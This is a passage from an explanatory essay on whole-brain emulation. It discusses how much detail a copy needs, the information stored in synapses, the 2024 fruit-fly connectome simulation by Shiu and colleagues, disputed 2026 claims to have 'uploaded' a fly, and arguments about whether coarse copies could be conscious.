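The LSD example also shows why the kind of error can matter more than its size. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, and a model gets each one wrong by about 1%. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 0.01%. If the model makes every input 1% too strong, the total is wrong by 1%. Rounding off connection strengths produces mostly independent errors, whereas leaving out a chemical that acts on the whole brain produces correlated errors.

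Even a small error in the transition rule can grow as the simulation runs. If each step doubles the error, one part in a million becomes larger than 1 after 20 steps. An approximate Simone might soon be thinking about breakfast while the original is worrying about the rent. Both could still be conscious, so a copy that only has to be conscious may lose more detail than one that has to share the original's next thought.

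### Counting bits

A shadow keeps too little information, and the information it keeps isn't relevant, but a copy can have only one of these problems.

An uncompressed film of Simone, with 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, 24 bits of colour per pixel and 25 frames a second, takes up about 5 billion bits a second. In a crude running model of her brain, each of about 80 billion neurons is either on or off, so the model's state at any moment takes about 80 billion bits, about the same as 16 seconds of film. An hour of film contains far more bits, but they describe her skin, her jumper and the wall behind her. The film is also only a recording, while switching on a neuron in the model can change what other neurons do. The crude model may still have lost something essential, but the film has lost nearly everything that features in any theory of consciousness.

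People who discuss uploading often quote a figure of about 10^15 bits for the information stored in a human brain's synapses. This is the number of synapses, usually put at 10^14 to 10^15, multiplied by the number of bits each one can store.

A synapse's size roughly indicates its strength, so the second number depends on how many sizes the brain can reliably tell apart. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues estimated this from electron microscope images of a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They compared pairs of synapses that one neuron's output fibre had made on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had the same history of signals, so any difference in their sizes reflected noise. These differences were small enough, compared with the whole range of sizes, for about 26 sizes to be distinguishable. Each synapse could therefore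 store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the total is between 4.7 × 10^14 and 4.7 × 10^15 bits.

The 10^15 bits needed to describe the synapses equal only about 56 hours of the film of Simone, at 5 billion bits a second. Vasco's figure for describing a brain at the smallest physical scale was about 10^101 bits, so anyone who thinks the synapses are enough accepts losing almost all of that detail.

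The estimate covers only the strengths of the synapses. A copy also needs to record where they go, and identifying one target among 80 billion neurons takes up to 37 bits, about eight times as many as the strength. The real figure would be lower, because most connections are local and so take fewer bits to describe. The estimate also leaves out which neurons are firing, what kinds of cell they are, and which chemicals surround them. But it could be too high for this purpose, since some differences in synapse size that the brain can distinguish might not affect experience. In one forum exchange, a participant who identified himself with these 10^15 bits was asked whether he would let surgeons replace his brain with a computer that held them. He said no because he distrusted the surgery, not the philosophy.

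### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The best-known model of a whole brain's wiring is of a fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons using a connectome of about 50 million synapses. They predicted which chemical each neuron releases and used that to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours.

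Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T
dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is its input. Without input, v leaks back towards rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, g jumps up or down by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Because g fades faster than v can respond, a single synapse raises v by about 0.04 millivolts at most. It therefore takes about 160 excitatory synapses acting at once to make a resting neuron fire.

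Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, and took the others from earlier research. They left out the shapes of the neurons, the differences between receptors, direct electrical connections, neurons that communicate without spikes, long-range chemical signals and internal states such as hunger. They also assumed that every neuron is silent until something excites it.

Despite all this, the model did well. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts part of the fly's feeding tube. To test whether the wiring was responsible, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. MN9 became active in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled strengths. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, and experiments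 on living flies confirmed this.

In the largest test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and recorded which ones made the feeding tube extend.

| | Tube extended | Tube did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which may be the source of the 95% accuracy in predicting behaviour that Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports. This percentage makes the model look better than it is, because predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Of the 11 it made, 10 were correct, and these covered 10 of the 14 types that cause extension. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% agreed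 with experiment, or 84% if this screen is excluded.

The mistakes are useful because some can be traced to particular omissions. The model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Phantom would not affect MN9. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which may free the feeding circuit to act, but every neuron in the model starts out silent, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also leaves out certain signalling chemicals, and it was wrong about a type called Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that neurons need to make those chemicals, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

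So for feeding, at least, researchers can find out which losses matter by comparing the model with a fly. The same comparison shows that the model isn't strictly a homomorphic image of the fly's brain. Hungry and well-fed flies can react differently to the same taste, but the model has no variable for hunger. It gives both flies the same state, just as the low and high labels merge different states of the four-state counter, so no fixed rule can predict from that state what each fly will do. The model can still be a good approximation in the conditions the team tested.

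### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The team had joined the brain model of Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints.

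Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate some of the model's sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates the effects. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands such as "turn" or "groom". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. The team chose some of these conversions by hand. The brain model's visual activity looks impressive in the video but had little influence on what the virtual fly did, and the team calls it somewhat "decorative".

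*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, do what the controllers do in the simulation. A short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model, and the video would look much the same. This is a strong objection to treating the video as evidence of a copied brain, but not to the earlier tests of the brain model, which compared the activity of particular neurons with experimental results.

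Two weeks later, researchers made a similar point using a network based on a nematode's connectome. It could also control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A reviewer of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, described it as a deliberate reduction to triviality, in which training produced convincing fly behaviour from absurd biological assumptions. If a network based on a worm's wiring can be trained to walk like a fly, walking like a fly is poor evidence that a model has kept a fly's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that needs no connectome, because its makers trained an artificial network on recordings of how flies walk and fly.

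Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay answers that any model with some real wiring would then be a partial upload, including the ones Eon borrowed. It reserves "upload" for a copy that can do everything the original animal could, including in new situations. Carboncopies, which also responded to the announcement, asked the field to agree on definitions and criteria for success.

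The next wave of claims came in September 2026, after the release of a male fly's connectome with over 166,000 neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, so a simulation can now extend below the neck. Enthusiasts soon built demonstrations in which the fly brain appeared to play video games. Mineault (2026) examined how they worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. The Beat Saber demonstration's creator said that it had learned a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or altered its connections, so the original wiring may have contributed very little.

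Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. His evidence supports the first conclusion well. The second needs a theory of which missing parts matter to consciousness, and we don't know whether living flies are conscious.

A mouse brain is much harder to emulate than a fly's. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon wants to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. That is about 500 times as many neurons as the fly has. In a simulation of the mouse cortex announced in November 2025, the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners ran about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. They gave the neurons realistic shapes and electrical properties but assembled the wiring from data on many animals, so the result isn't a copy of any particular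 mouse. The fly model, by contrast, has one animal's wiring but crude neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, treat recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and simulating it as three separate areas of work, and a convincing emulation would presumably need all three.

### Coarse duplicates

One participant in the 2010 discussion of simplicio's argument accepted Chalmers's fading qualia argument but thought it supported very little. They argued that it gives us a good reason to attribute experience to a fine-grained functional duplicate of a person but no reason to attribute it to a coarse-grained one.

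This is right about Chalmers's argument, which works only if the chips do exactly what the old neurons did. If surgeons replaced a hundred neurons with one averaged unit, the surrounding neurons would receive different signals and might behave differently. The patient might even notice that the colours have gone dull and complain, and this correct report would not be absurd in the way Joe's mistakes are. So the argument doesn't cover coarse copies, but that is not evidence that they feel nothing.

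A participant in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum took the opposite view, that a copy needn't duplicate a brain's causal structure exactly, as long as errors don't build up and put the copy in a state that no plausible conscious brain could be in. The participant reasoned that neurons are noisy, and that we assume other people are conscious even though no two people have the same wiring.

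That condition is hard to meet. Simone and her neighbour differ in billions of synapses, yet both are conscious, which is a good reason to think that the exact strengths of particular synapses don't matter. But both have neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole populations of neurons respond, and neurons that fire spontaneously. We therefore can't infer from their differences whether a copy could be conscious without these features, which the fly model lacks. Natural variation suggests that a copy can have small errors that resemble the differences between people and still be conscious, but a coarse model also makes other kinds of error.

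A more optimistic commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compared brains with artificial neural networks, which often keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their values. The commenter argued that every neuron in a tiny nervous system may have its own function, but in a large one the neurons become more interchangeable and the pattern of connections matters more. Crude models of neurons might then be good enough for a mouse or a person, even if they fail for a worm.

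Mineault describes a difference between species that makes this less certain. Flies' brains are very similar from one fly to the next, and their wiring largely determines what they do, while much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A synapse count doesn't record the synapses' exact strengths, so it may miss more of what a mouse has learned than of what a fly was born with. The artificial networks also show only that performance can survive the damage. As in Mallah's partial-brain argument, a system might keep producing the right reports after losing some or all of its experience.

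Drugs and injuries provide some evidence about which features of a human brain a copy needs, because they remove or disturb one feature while leaving most of the others alone. If patients remain clearly conscious without a particular feature, a copy can probably do without it too, at least when everything else is in place. These results don't justify a model that drops all such features together, because one may be expendable only while another compensates for it. In Shiu and colleagues' simulated fly, silencing a single neuron usually had less effect on feeding when the sugar signal was strong, which suggests that other neurons could then compensate.
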